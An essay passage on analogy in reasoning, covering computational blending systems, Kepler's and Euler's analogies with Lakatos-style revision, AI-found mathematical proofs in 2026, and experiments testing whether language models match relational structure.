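*Towards a Computational- and Algorithmic-Level Account of Concept Blending* (Besold, Kühnberger and Plaza, 2017) uses Heuristic-Driven Theory Projection (HDTP), a program that can handle variables of this kind. The simple method always gives one best answer, but the richer one can give several, so HDTP ranks them by complexity and puts the least complex first. The calculation guarantees only that the result covers both descriptions. In one example, the horse is described as a mammal that has legs and a torso and can walk, and the dog as a mammal that has a tail and can drool. The generalisation is a mammal with some body part and some ability. It doesn't include legs or walking, which real horses and dogs share, because the description of the dog left them out.

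### Combining two cases into a third

*Conceptual blending*, a theory by Gilles Fauconnier and Mark Turner, describes how people combine parts of two ideas into a new one. A houseboat, for example, is both a home and a vessel. Besold and colleagues point out that the theory doesn't specify how the process works, and they use *amalgams* to specify it. To make an amalgam, a program generalises the descriptions of two ideas until they no longer conflict, and then joins them. Given a red French sedan and a blue German minivan, the program can drop "French" from the first description and "blue" and "minivan" from the second, then combine what remains into a red German sedan.

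Their system combines HDTP with amalgams. In one run, it received short descriptions of a horse and a bird:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Describe the horse (target) | A mammal with legs and a torso that can walk |
| Describe the bird (source) | A member of the bird group with legs, a torso and wings that can walk, fly and lay eggs |
| Find what they share | Something with legs and a torso that can walk |
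| Generalise the bird | Something with legs, a torso and wings that can walk, fly and lay eggs |
| Add this to the horse | A mammal with legs, a torso and wings that can walk, fly and lay eggs |
| Check for contradictions and repair | A mammal with legs, a torso and wings that can walk and fly |

The output is Pegasus, the winged horse of Greek myth. The system had to remove egg-laying from the description of the bird and start again, because its background knowledge included the rule that mammals don't lay eggs. The same method combined a toothbrush with a pocketknife to produce a folding toothbrush, which is a real product.

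The system counts a blend as new if it is neither identical to an input nor just part of one, and as useful if it contains no contradiction. Besold and colleagues acknowledge that this standard of usefulness may be too simple. The result also depends heavily on the system's background knowledge. If that knowledge had included the fact that horses can't fly, the system would have rejected Pegasus as well. If it had included nothing about mammals and eggs, the system would have accepted a flying horse that lays eggs.

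The method is also closer to analogy than to blending in general, because it keeps all of the horse's features and only adds some from the bird, much as SME adds statements to a target. Besold and colleagues made this choice for simplicity and say that their approach could also drop features from both cases. The result differs from an ordinary analogy mainly in how people use it. The statement that horses can fly is false as a candidate inference but acceptable in a description of an imaginary animal.

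### Kepler's analogies for the force that moves the planets

All these programs complete an analogy in one run, whereas Johannes Kepler worked on the same few analogies for 25 years. In 1596, he tried to explain why planets further from the Sun move more slowly. He proposed that either each planet has its own moving soul, weaker in the more distant planets, or a single soul in the Sun moves them all and acts more weakly at a distance. He favoured the second explanation and compared the Sun's influence to its light, which also grows fainter with distance.

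In *Astronomia Nova* (1609), Kepler compared light in detail with the power that moves the planets. Light travels unseen through empty space and is visible only when it strikes something, so the moving power could likewise cross the space between the Sun and a planet. But an eclipse blocks light without stopping any planet, so the power can't be light itself. Kepler also compared the power to a current that carries the planets around a rotating Sun like boats, and to a magnet. A magnet attracts at one end and repels at the other, which might explain why a planet moves closer to the Sun and then away again.

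When Kepler republished his first book in 1621, he added a note telling readers to replace the word "soul" with "force". He had once believed that a soul moved the planets, he explained, but had concluded that something that weakens with distance, as light does, must be physical. This changed the concept as well as the word. A soul might move a planet for its own reasons, but a force has a strength at each distance, which an astronomer can try to calculate.

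The new concept was still partly wrong. Kepler thought the force pushed planets along their orbits, while in Newton's theory it pulls them towards the Sun. He also thought it weakened in proportion to distance. Kepler knew that light weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does in Newton's theory, but his careful attention to a difference between the cases led him to reject this better answer. Light spreads in every direction, and he thought the force spread only in the plane of the planets' orbits.

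Gentner, Brem and colleagues (1997), in *Analogy and creativity in the works of Johannes Kepler*, consider whether Kepler was unusual because he thought of more analogies than other people or because he worked harder on each one. They suspect that this work matters more than it seems, because it reveals more of the inferences. They also conjecture that it makes later analogies easier to find, since it leads the thinker to redescribe different cases in common terms. The study by Clement and colleagues makes this plausible, but the case of one exceptional person can't confirm it. Kepler also had the best observations of Mars then available, and his account of why he stopped attributing planetary motion to souls dates from long after the change.

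Ernest Rutherford's model of the atom may be a second example. In J. J. Thomson's earlier model, electrons sat inside a sphere of positive charge. Researchers in Rutherford's laboratory then fired particles at metal foil and found that a few bounced back. According to the reconstruction that Gentner and Wolff follow, Rutherford probably noticed that such a particle follows a path like that of a comet around the Sun. That suggested the atom had a small, massive centre. Thomson's model had no such centre, so Rutherford had to rearrange the whole model and put the positive charge in the middle. The evidence for this account is indirect and includes notes in the margins of Rutherford's copy of Newton.

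New analogies can also leave people worse off, at least for a while. In an unpublished analysis, Gentner and Gentner assessed whether people thought of electricity as flowing water or as a moving crowd. They then taught some people more about the model they already used and taught others the opposite model. They expected the second model to help with problems that the first was poorly suited to, but the people who switched did worse than the others. Gentner and Wolff suggest that those who switched had only partly reorganised their ideas and had no consistent model left. The training was brief, so the result doesn't show what long practice would do.

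### How creative each mechanism is

Boden's three kinds of creativity help to separate these mechanisms, although the boundaries depend on what counts as a rule:

| Mechanism | Kind of creativity | What the designer still supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Copycat's changing descriptions | Exploratory | The concepts, the links between them and the codelets |
| Re-representation | Combinational, by allowing new matches | The hierarchy of relations or the parts they break into |
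| Anti-unification | Combinational, and transformational if the agent goes on to use the schema as a new concept | Descriptions of both cases |
| Amalgams | Combinational | Descriptions, background knowledge and a standard of usefulness |
| Reorganising a theory, as Kepler did | Transformational | In programs, the repair rules and the preferences between theories |

Copycat reached the answer wyz by swapping concepts that its network already listed as opposites, although the answer feels like it breaks a rule. The program was therefore searching a space that its designers had defined, even if they hadn't worked out every answer in it.

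Anti-unification comes closest to answering the objection that analogy only rearranges existing ideas. The formula with Q contains no symbol for pressure or temperature, and an agent can apply it to voltage, which appeared in neither case. But the formula only records a similarity until the agent uses it to describe something else. One could test this by giving the agent a battery and a wire and seeing whether it looks for a quantity that is greater at one end before anyone has labelled such a quantity.

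Language models can now turn ordinary text into descriptions of this kind, so a person no longer has to write each one by hand. This weakens the complaint that the designer picked the relevant facts, but the model's training influences which relations it names. HOTTER-THAN may also still need redescribing before it matches anything. Deutsch's point about goals still applies, because someone has to decide that the coffee is worth explaining or give the agent a way to decide.

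## A mathematical conjecture followed from analogy to proof

Most of the conjectures so far have been about physical things, and a claim about those can pass every test and still be false. A mathematical conjecture can be proved, but analogy is still only the starting point. For example, of all rectangles with the same perimeter, the square has the largest area. This suggests that of all boxes with the same surface area, the cube has the largest volume. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which gives this example, notes that mathematicians almost always use analogies only to show that a conjecture is worth investigating.

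The mathematician George Pólya studied a bolder case, in which Leonhard Euler found the exact value of this sum:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + 1/25 + …

Jacques Bernoulli had tried and failed to find the exact sum of the reciprocals of the squares, 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + ..., and asked anyone who succeeded to let him know. Even a good approximation takes work, because the first thousand terms still leave an error of about 0.001. Euler found a faster method and calculated 1.644934, but he wanted the exact value.

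### Euler's derivation

The source of Euler's analogy was the ordinary polynomial, such as 1 − x²/4. The roots of a polynomial are the values of x that make it zero, here 2 and −2. If a polynomial equals 1 when x is 0 and has the roots r₁ to rₙ, then

p(x) = (1 − x/r₁)(1 − x/r₂) … (1 − x/rₙ)

In the example, (1 − x/2)(1 + x/2) = 1 − x²/4. So the base fact of the analogy is that the roots of a polynomial and its value at 0 determine it completely, provided that the list of roots includes any complex roots and repeats any repeated ones.

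The target was the sine function, which equals a sum of powers of x that never ends. Euler treated it as a polynomial of infinite degree:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| 1. Write sine as a series | sin x = x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − … |
| 2. Divide by x | sin(x)/x = 1 − x²/6 + x⁴/120 − … |
| 3. List the roots | π, −π, 2π, −2π, 3π, −3π, … |
| 4. Write one factor for each root | sin(x)/x = (1 − x/π)(1 + x/π)(1 − x/2π)(1 + x/2π) … |
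| 5. Multiply the factors in pairs | sin(x)/x = (1 − x²/π²)(1 − x²/4π²)(1 − x²/9π²) … |
| 6. Find the coefficient of x² in the product | −(1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + …) |
| 7. Set it equal to the coefficient in step 2 | 1/6 = 1/π² + 1/4π² + 1/9π² + … |
| 8. Multiply by π² | π²/6 = 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … |

Euler used the analogy at step 4. The base fact is that a finite polynomial equals the product of its factors, and the candidate inference is that an infinite series does too. PlanetMath's *Basel problem derivation* states this assumption explicitly. Step 6 also extends a finite rule, by multiplying out infinitely many factors as if there were finitely many.

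The rule about roots doesn't hold for all infinite series. The function eˣ is never zero, so multiplying sin(x)/x by it leaves the roots unchanged. The value at 0 is still 1, because e⁰ = 1. But the series is now 1 + x + x²/3 + …, and if it also equalled the product in step 5, the sum of the reciprocal squares would be −π²/3, which is impossible because they are all positive. *Basel Problem with Integrals* (Sandifer, 2004) makes the same criticism of Euler's 1734 solution: sin(x)/x does equal the product, but having the same roots and the same value at 0 doesn't prove it.

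The problem doesn't arise in the source, because a polynomial multiplied by eˣ is no longer a polynomial. An agent that looked only at polynomials would have no reason to think of this exception.

### How Euler tested the result

Euler knew he was taking a risk, and he tested the consequences of step 4 in several ways. He first compared π²/6, which is about 1.644934, with his earlier calculation, and the two agreed to the last digit.

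He also compared the coefficients of higher powers of x. The coefficient of x⁴ gives the sum of the reciprocals of the fourth powers:

1 + 1/16 + 1/81 + 1/256 + … = π⁴/90

This too agreed with a direct calculation.

Finally, he used the method on a series whose sum he already knew. The function 1 − sin x has roots at π/2, −3π/2, 5π/2, −7π/2 and so on. Each is a double root, because the curve touches zero there without crossing it, so each factor appears twice:

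1 − sin x = (1 − 2x/π)² (1 + 2x/3π)² (1 − 2x/5π)² …

The coefficient of x is −1 on the left and −4/π + 4/3π − 4/5π + … on the right. Setting them equal gives Leibniz's famous series, π/4 = 1 − 1/3 + 1/5 − ….

Together, these tests rule out errors that a single test would miss. Suppose that sin(x)/x were the product multiplied by an unwanted factor e^(cx²). The sum of the reciprocal squares would then be π²(1/6 + c), so the numerical check rules out any c larger than about one ten-millionth. A factor of e^(cx⁴) would pass that check because it doesn't affect the coefficient of x², but it would change the sum of the reciprocal fourth powers. However, there are infinitely many coefficients, so no finite number of such tests could prove that the two sides are equal.

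Pólya drew two principles from Euler's behaviour. A conjecture becomes more credible when someone verifies a new consequence of it, or when a similar conjecture becomes more credible. The success with Leibniz's series illustrates the second principle, because it supports treating a different function as an infinite polynomial. Pólya didn't think such support could replace a proof. *Euler and Heuristic Reasoning* quotes his warning that it is bad "to mix up heuristic reasoning with rigorous proof".

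Euler kept looking, and eventually proved the value π²/6 by a different method that mathematicians accepted as rigorous. The original factorisation had to wait longer. Harvard's *Math 22a Fall 2018* (2018) credits its justification to later theorems by Karl Weierstrass and Jacques Hadamard. For a function like this one, with value 1 at 0 and roots in pairs such as π and −π, Hadamard's theorem implies that

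f(x) = e^(bx) × (the product over its roots)

provided that f grows no faster than exponentially anywhere in the complex plane. The sine function meets this condition. Since sin(x)/x has the same value at x and −x, b must be 0, and step 5 follows. Multiplying by eˣ makes b equal to 1, so the theorem covers the counterexample as well.

### Revising a conjecture with counterexamples

The corrected rule contains a condition on growth that nobody would have thought to add to the rule for polynomials. The philosopher Imre Lakatos described how counterexamples lead mathematicians to conditions of this kind in *Proofs and Refutations*, which draws on both Pólya and Popper. His main example is another conjecture of Euler's, that for any solid with flat faces,

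corners − edges + faces = 2

A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has twice as many of everything, so it gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians can respond in several ways:

| Response | What it does to the conjecture |
|---|---|
| Monster-barring | Keeps the conjecture and redefines "solid" so that the hollow cube doesn't count as one |
| Exception-barring | Limits the conjecture to a safe class, such as solids without hollows or dents |
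| Lemma-incorporation | Finds the step of the proof that fails and makes it a condition of the theorem |

The usual proof removes one face and stretches the rest of the surface flat. This is impossible with the hollow cube because its surface is in two separate pieces. Lemma-incorporation therefore limits the theorem to solids whose surface can be flattened this way. It is the most informative response because it explains why the theorem fails for the hollow cube. In Euler's other problem, excluding functions that contain a factor of eˣ would be exception-barring, whereas Hadamard's theorem identifies what the factorisation depends on.

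A program called HRL turns these methods into algorithms. Its agents exchange conjectures and counterexamples. Each runs a copy of HR, a program by Simon Colton that builds new concepts from old ones and looks for statements that hold for all its examples. An agent given only the numbers 2, 3, 5, 6 and 10 could conjecture that every whole number has an even number of divisors. Another agent could reply with the counterexamples 4, 9 and 16, which have three, three and five divisors. If the agents have the concept of a square number, they can revise the conjecture to exclude squares, which makes it true.

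A later version of HR invented integer sequences and generated new classification theorems in algebra. Those results are evidence that a program can form useful concepts, but weaker evidence that Lakatos's methods improve its conjectures. Like the analogy programs, HR needs someone to supply its starting concepts.

### Markov chains and Erdős problem 1196

In 2026, AI systems solved many open problems in mathematics, and some of their proofs join fields that mathematicians had not explicitly connected. One of the best documented of these proofs is about *primitive sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes are one example and {6, 10, 15} is another. In 1966, Paul Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the largest possible sum of 1/(n log n) over a primitive set approaches 1 as the set's smallest member grows. The best proven upper bound on this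 limit was about 1.399 until OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro proved the conjecture.

Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Primitive Sets and von Mangoldt Chains*, explain the method as a Markov chain, which is a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now. The chain starts at a number and keeps dividing. It can divide n only by a power of a prime, and it divides by a power of p with probability log p / log n. From 12, there are three possible moves:

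| Divide by | Move to | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | log 2 / log 12, or about 28% |
| 3 | 4 | log 3 / log 12, or about 44% |
| 4 | 3 | log 2 / log 12, or about 28% |

The probabilities add up to 1 because 12 = 2 × 2 × 3, so log 12 = log 2 + log 2 + log 3.

Every number the chain reaches divides all the earlier ones, so the chain can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting each member therefore add up to at most 1. In one version of the proof, a chain runs upwards from 1 and visits each large number n with probability very close to 1/(n log n). The sum Erdős asked about can then exceed 1 only by a small amount, which shrinks as the members get larger.

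Alexeev and colleagues point out that earlier work had implicitly used another chain, which always divides by the largest prime factor and so goes from 12 to 4, 2 and 1. That chain gives only a bound of about 1.78. Terence Tao, a co-author, says in a blog post also called *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* that the technique looks very natural in retrospect, although nobody had used it explicitly.

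According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, the model found the proof in about 80 minutes, and Tao considered the link between the structure of integers and Markov processes "a meaningful contribution" beyond the problem itself. Jared Lichtman, who had held the previous record, compared the proof to a chess opening that experts had overlooked out of habit and taste. In the prompt, which a reader posted in the online discussion *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, the user told the model not to search the internet and that the proof may need "non-trivial, creative and novel elements", but didn't suggest a field to borrow from.

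With further help from AI, Alexeev and colleagues have since used the method to prove a second conjecture from 1966 and to give a shorter proof of a theorem that Lichtman had spent years on. They had to adapt it for some of these results because the chain can jump directly from 12 to 3, missing every number with exactly two prime factors. Other mathematicians found versions for polynomials and for permutations, where removing a cycle corresponds to dividing by a factor. The method is hard to extend to a related question about sets of real numbers because nothing there seems to correspond to divisibility.

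### Borrowed tools and a new construction

A second result concerns a limit that Erdős conjectured in 1946 on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a simple square grid gives about 2n. According to OpenAI, a rescaled grid does slightly better, and for decades most mathematicians believed that nothing could do much better than that. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture, again with ideas from what Quanta Magazine describes as a distant branch of mathematics.

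Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model used existing tools, apparently for the first time on this problem. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new". Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, suggested that people had also missed the answer because they believed the conjecture and so did not look hard for a counterexample. If so, the model's advantage may have come partly from pursuing one.

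The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released in October 2026, seems less like a transfer. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that it can be extremely hard to satisfy many constraints at once, even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes the first impressions of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She said that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and that it is "some crazy recursive construction".

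A code here is a way of writing information with enough redundancy that a test of a few symbols can detect errors. Moshkovitz said the new code was neither of two familiar ones, the long code and the short code. That is evidence against simple borrowing, but it doesn't exclude analogy. The model could have kept the general plan of earlier proofs, in which a code and a test play particular roles, and invented a new code to fill the first role. This would resemble PHINEAS inventing a substance to take the place of water. Moshkovitz was writing on the day of the release, when almost nobody had understood the proof, so mathematicians may yet find precedents for it.

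### What a proof leaves out

Comparing a proof with earlier work can show that it uses tools from another field, but not that the model found those tools by analogy. The model could have reached the same proof of problem 1196 by noticing that a random process and a set of divisors have the same structure, by remembering that a certain formula for log n often helps with sums over divisors, or by trying many approaches and keeping the one that worked.

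Even which fields the analogy seems to connect depends partly on who describes the proof. Tao thought that the model's paper had inadvertently revealed the link to Markov processes, while Lichtman emphasised that it stayed in the language of analysis where people had been tempted to switch to probability. Alexeev and colleagues show that many of their arguments can also be expressed as flows through a network, without a random process. A reader who saw only that version might conclude that the model had drawn an analogy between numbers and network flows.

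References are not a reliable guide to where a proof's ideas came from either. Moshkovitz found the citations in the Unique Games proof "often irrelevant and confusing". The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function whose value at 2 is Euler's sum, is an extreme case. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to produce the proof as 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The code can establish that the theorem is true without recording which analogies, if any, suggested the approach.

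The evidence is better for Euler, because he wrote about his method, his doubts and his reasons for trusting it. A model's written explanation would be weaker evidence, since the model could find the proof some other way and then produce a plausible account of an analogy. A more direct test would be to remove Markov chains, the source of the analogy, from the model's training. If the model could then no longer solve problem 1196 but remained equally good at other problems about integers, that would show that the proof depended on this knowledge. Researchers would still have to find out whether the model had matched the two structures or only learned that certain formulas tend to appear together.

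## Whether language models match structure or surface

A language model can complete an analogy correctly by matching the relations in two cases, or because its training text made one word likely to follow others. Both processes can produce the same answer to a well-known analogy, so researchers have tested models on problems unlikely to be in their training data and have examined what happens inside the models as they answer.

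### GPT-3 against students

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Webb, Holyoak and Lu, 2022) compared OpenAI's GPT-3 with people, mostly university students, on four kinds of problem. The model had no practice on any of them.

| Test | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Fill in the last cell of a three-by-three grid of numbers that follow a rule | GPT-3 did better (odds ratio 1.88) |
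| Letter strings | If abcd changes to abce, change ijkl in the same way | GPT-3 did better (1.76) |
| Word analogies | Choose the word that completes "a is to b as c is to …" | GPT-3 did as well or better on three sets of problems, slightly worse on a fourth |
| Stories | Choose which of two stories is analogous to a third | Students did better (0.37) |

An odds ratio above 1 means that GPT-3 did better than the students. If students solved 60% of the digit matrices, a ratio of 1.88 would mean that GPT-3 solved about 74%. Webb and colleagues invented these matrices, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the answers. GPT-3 tended to fail on the same kinds of problem as the students.

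The stories are the most direct test of systematicity. The model had to choose between two stories. Both shared individual events with the source story, but only one shared its causes. When the characters and setting differed from the source's, GPT-3 did not reliably pick the story with the same causes more often than chance. GPT-4 did better in an early trial.

### Scrambled alphabets

Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and later Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell (who co-wrote Copycat), objected that GPT-3 might depend on familiar material. Training text contains the alphabet in its usual order many times, so both pairs of researchers scrambled it. *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (Long, Xu and Parhi, 2026) reports that Lewis and Mitchell found GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all became much less accurate, while people did about as well as before. According to *Structural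 Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026), Lewis and Mitchell also replaced the letters with other symbols. One kind of error put a fixed letter at the end of the string instead of the next letter in the sequence, much like Copycat's less inventive answer, xyd.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the scrambled problems also test counting. Suppose one part of the scrambled alphabet runs k w b f z t, a later part runs q a h v g m, and the string q a h v changes to q a h m. The letter m comes two places after v, so k w b f should change to k w b t, because t comes two places after f. Solving this requires counting along an unfamiliar list, and language models were bad at counting at the time.

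To test this explanation, Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run code. Without being told to, it used code to look up the position of each letter, which turned the first pair of strings into 12, 13, 14, 15 and 12, 13, 14, 17. It then solved 40 of 60 problems with a step of one place and 30 of 60 with a step of two, about as well as people did. It did significantly worse without code. The results were nearly the same with a new scrambled alphabet, so GPT-4 had probably not memorised the problems.

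The reply shows that a low score on these problems doesn't prove that a model can't match relations. But counting is more closely tied to analogy here than Webb and colleagues suggest. Turning letters into positions re-represents the problem, because it makes the step from v to m look the same as the step from f to t. Chalmers and colleagues would have called that the hard part. GPT-4 usually used this redescription without being told to. But when it had to extend a sequence by a step of two, it mostly assumed a step of one instead of checking with code, and got nine out of ten problems wrong.

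Some wrong answers were also reasonable. If x k l y w changes to x y l k w, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the scrambled alphabet, which begins x y l k w, but swapping the second and fourth letters also produces this change. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 followed a valid alternative rule. Lewis and Mitchell had found a similar share, 39%, among people's errors.

### The same test in 2026

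Long and colleagues gave each of five newer models 1,200 of these problems. The models could reason at length before answering, but the researchers do not describe letting them run code.

| Model | Step of one place | Step of two places |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99% | 97% |
| Kimi-K3 | 91% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81% | 76% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64% | 63% |
| GLM-5.3 | 59% | 30% |

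In the 2024 study, people averaged 51.5% with a step of two places. Four of the five models now score higher than that, and GPT-5.4 is near the maximum. The claim that language models as a group fail on altered alphabets is therefore out of date, although GLM-5.3's score still halves when the step gets larger.

The test has two weaknesses. The problems have been public for years, so the newer models may have trained on them, and Long and colleagues used only one scrambled alphabet. The scoring may also be too strict, because Long and colleagues accepted only one answer to each problem. The models often failed to repair a sequence with one wrong letter. With a step of two, Kimi-K3 solved 48% of these problems, GLM-5.3 7% and Qwen3.8-27B 3%. When GPT-4 got all ten such problems wrong in 2024, each of its answers followed an alternative rule that also fitted the example.

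### Stories and sermons

Letter strings have far less structure than stories. *When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, 2026) uses short stories people wrote to illustrate proverbs. In one, a business owner looks back on years of hardship without regret, and in another, a young presenter becomes stronger with every setback. Given one story, the model has to rank 20 others, placing those that illustrate the same proverb at the top.

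The score is *mean average precision*. For each correct story, the researchers calculate the share of stories ranked at or above it that are correct, then average these shares. If the model ranks the only two correct stories first and fourth, it scores (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1.

GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82. Two small open Llama 3 models scored about 0.35 and put pairs of stories in the correct order less than half the time, which is no better than guessing.

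McGovern and colleagues also studied the Llama models with *probes*, small programs that learn to predict the right answer from a model's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, that activity must contain the information, whether or not the model uses it. For the stories, the best probe also scored only 0.35, hardly better than the 0.32 from measuring how similar the internal representations of two stories were.

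The results were very different for a second task, finding lines with parallel wording in the Latin sermons of Augustine of Hippo. One passage, in translation, includes the lines "satiety might thirst" and "life might die". Probes scored 0.93 on the smallest Llama model, but the model scored only 0.18 when asked directly. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the model encodes these parallels but can't use them when prompted.

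Their own control test casts doubt on this. Parallel lines usually stand close together in a sermon, and a rule based only on distance scored 0.98. The probes used representations of lines within the whole sermon, which can carry information about position. The prompts listed the candidates in random order, so the probes may have had a clue that the prompted model lacked. The task is also closer to matching surface than to matching structure, in the sense of shared causes, because the parallels are largely in the wording.

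### Changing the rule inside a model

A probe can find information that a model doesn't use to produce its answer. Changing the model's internal activity and checking whether the answer changes is more informative, and Wessel (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*.

Wessel's problems use random words in one of two patterns. The third word repeats either the first, as in "lamp, frog, lamp", or the second, as in "lamp, frog, frog". The model sees some examples and then has to add the third word to a new pair. The meanings of the words don't help, so a correct answer depends on the pattern.

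In 2025, Yang and colleagues found three groups of *attention heads* that handle such problems. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that pass information between words. The first group turns the words into something like the variables A and B, the second predicts the next variable, and the third finds the word this variable stands for.

Wessel recorded the activity of the last two groups while the model Gemma 2-2B completed a pair of words after ten examples. Wessel then copied this activity into a run with the same pair and no examples, where nothing in the prompt indicated which pattern to follow:

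| Pattern in the ten examples | Followed the pattern before copying | After copying |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the first word | 1% | 56% |
| Repeat the second word | 8% | 73% |

The prompt was the same in both cases, so the copied activity must have determined which word the model repeated. Copying activity from randomly chosen heads had almost no effect.

The copied activity might have carried the answer instead of the rule. To test this, Wessel copied only the second group's activity, taking it from examples that used entirely different words. In Llama 3.1-8B, this worked almost as well as copying from examples with the same words (36% against 39% for the first pattern). It had about three-quarters of the same-word effect in Gemma and about half in Qwen 3-4B, another small model.

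This is good evidence that the models represent a relation at least partly separately from the words it relates, as structural matching requires. However, the relation is only "same as the first" or "same as the second". The three groups of heads grew stronger with more examples in the same way on simple letter strings, but Wessel leaves open whether anything similar happens with richer analogies.

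### How a small network learns a mapping

Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, studied how the ability to find a mapping develops during training. They describe each case as a *category*, which is a set of entities with a labelled relation between every two of them. An analogy is then a map F that pairs each entity x in the first category with an entity F(x) in the second and preserves every relation:

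r(F(x), F(y)) = r(x, y)

In category theory, a map that preserves structure in this way is called a *functor*. In the water and heat example, F would take the beaker to the coffee, the vial to the ice cube and the pipe to the bar. Any relation the beaker has to the vial must also hold between the coffee and the ice cube.

Minegishi and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on meaningless symbols. The training data included the relations in both categories and most of the corresponding pairs. A special symbol, f, marked each statement that one entity corresponds to another. The researchers then tested whether the networks could supply the pairs left out of the training data, a task like working out that the pipe corresponds to the bar.

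The networks learned in three stages. They first memorised the training data. They then learned to combine facts, as when someone works out that the mother of a person's father is that person's grandmother. The ability to complete the mapping came last, and it was fragile:

- With only 100 kinds of relation, it never appeared, presumably because too many entities had similar roles.
- With 1,000 kinds, it sometimes appeared and then faded as training continued.
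- Networks of medium width learned it more readily than narrower or wider ones.
- Deeper networks often failed until the researchers adjusted the learning rate.

A network represents each entity as a list of numbers, or *vector*, which is a position in a space with many dimensions. Before the networks could complete the mapping, the two categories came to have matching shapes in this space. An attention head then passed the vector for the entity x to the position of the symbol f, where the network added the two:

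F(x) ≈ x + f

One vector f works for every entity because the two shapes line up, so the same shift carries each point to its counterpart.

When Minegishi and colleagues put a similar puzzle in a prompt for Gemma 2, the vectors for corresponding entities moved closer together in the later layers, as the correct answer became more likely. Most of this evidence is correlational, unlike Wessel's. The main experiments were also easier than a real analogy, because the symbol f indicated that there was a mapping to find and the two categories matched almost perfectly. The networks had to find a counterpart, which is the mapping step, but did not have to copy across a statement missing from the target.

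### The parallelogram rule

Psychologists proposed a similar kind of addition for word analogies in 1973. If words are points in a space, then the answer to "a is to b as c is to what?" should lie near

d = c + b − a

The four points form a parallelogram. Their positions follow the same equation as analogical proportions, which used features that are either present or absent. For example, if puppy is at (2, 1), dog at (2, 5) and kitten at (6, 1), then cat should be near (6 + 2 − 2, 1 + 5 − 1), or (6, 5).

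In 2020, Peterson and colleagues found that the rule described people's answers poorly. Ignoring a and b and predicting a word similar to c worked better overall. In *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026), Liu, Marjieh and colleagues suspected that the problem was people's answers, not the rule. In a preregistered study, they gave six language models the same 846 problems. They then recruited 390 people to rate completed analogies from both the models and the earlier participants from 1 to 7.

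The raters slightly preferred the models' answers. GPT-5-mini had the largest advantage, at 0.18 points. Four other models had smaller ones, and Qwen3-32B had none. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to …", the models' answer "shock" scored 6.38, while the best human answer, "chaos", scored 5.62.

The models tended to do better when their answers came closer to completing a parallelogram and when they used rarer words. Liu and colleagues measured the parallelograms with GloVe, a set of word vectors based on which words tend to appear near each other in text. Choosing a word more similar to c slightly lowered the ratings. But for both models and people, similarity to c predicted the whole range of answers better than the parallelogram did. The parallelogram rule is therefore a better guide to which answers are good than to which answers people or models give.

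The models did better than people mainly because they gave fewer poor answers. A model's most common answer to a problem made up 85% of its responses on average, compared with 64% for people. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, no model did significantly better than people, and two did worse. The settings for the open models also excluded the least likely words, which would have removed some poor answers.

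Liu and colleagues found little sign that the models use the rule internally. Parallelograms in GloVe predicted people's ratings much better than parallelograms in the models' own representations. This doesn't contradict the work on small transformers, which learned to add vectors for a single mapping between artificial symbols. In Gemma 2, Minegishi and colleagues mainly measured how close the counterparts were, not whether the model added vectors. A large model may reach an answer that fits the parallelogram without adding vectors.

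### Whether the reasoning is only apparent

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models produce text that looks like reasoning without doing any. A model chooses each word according to probabilities it learned from human writing. People often write down their explanations and analogies, so text that follows the same patterns sounds reasoned. A model asked how the brain is like a computer can answer that both have different parts for different tasks, because many people have written this before.

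Floridi and colleagues suggest that high scores on analogy tests may come from similar material in the training data. They take models' failures on altered problems as evidence that the models learn templates rather than the underlying relations. GLM-5.3's results fit this description, but GPT-5.4's don't, unless it was trained on the scrambled problems.

A model chooses words by probability, but that doesn't explain what determines the probabilities. In Wessel's experiment, they depended on an internal signal for the rule. The signal still worked, at least in part, when it came from different words, which learned associations between particular words can't easily explain.

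Floridi and colleagues also point out that models don't connect words to the world as people do. This difference matters for other reasons, but it can't show that a model fails to match structure, because SME matches only structure and doesn't understand pressure or heat either.

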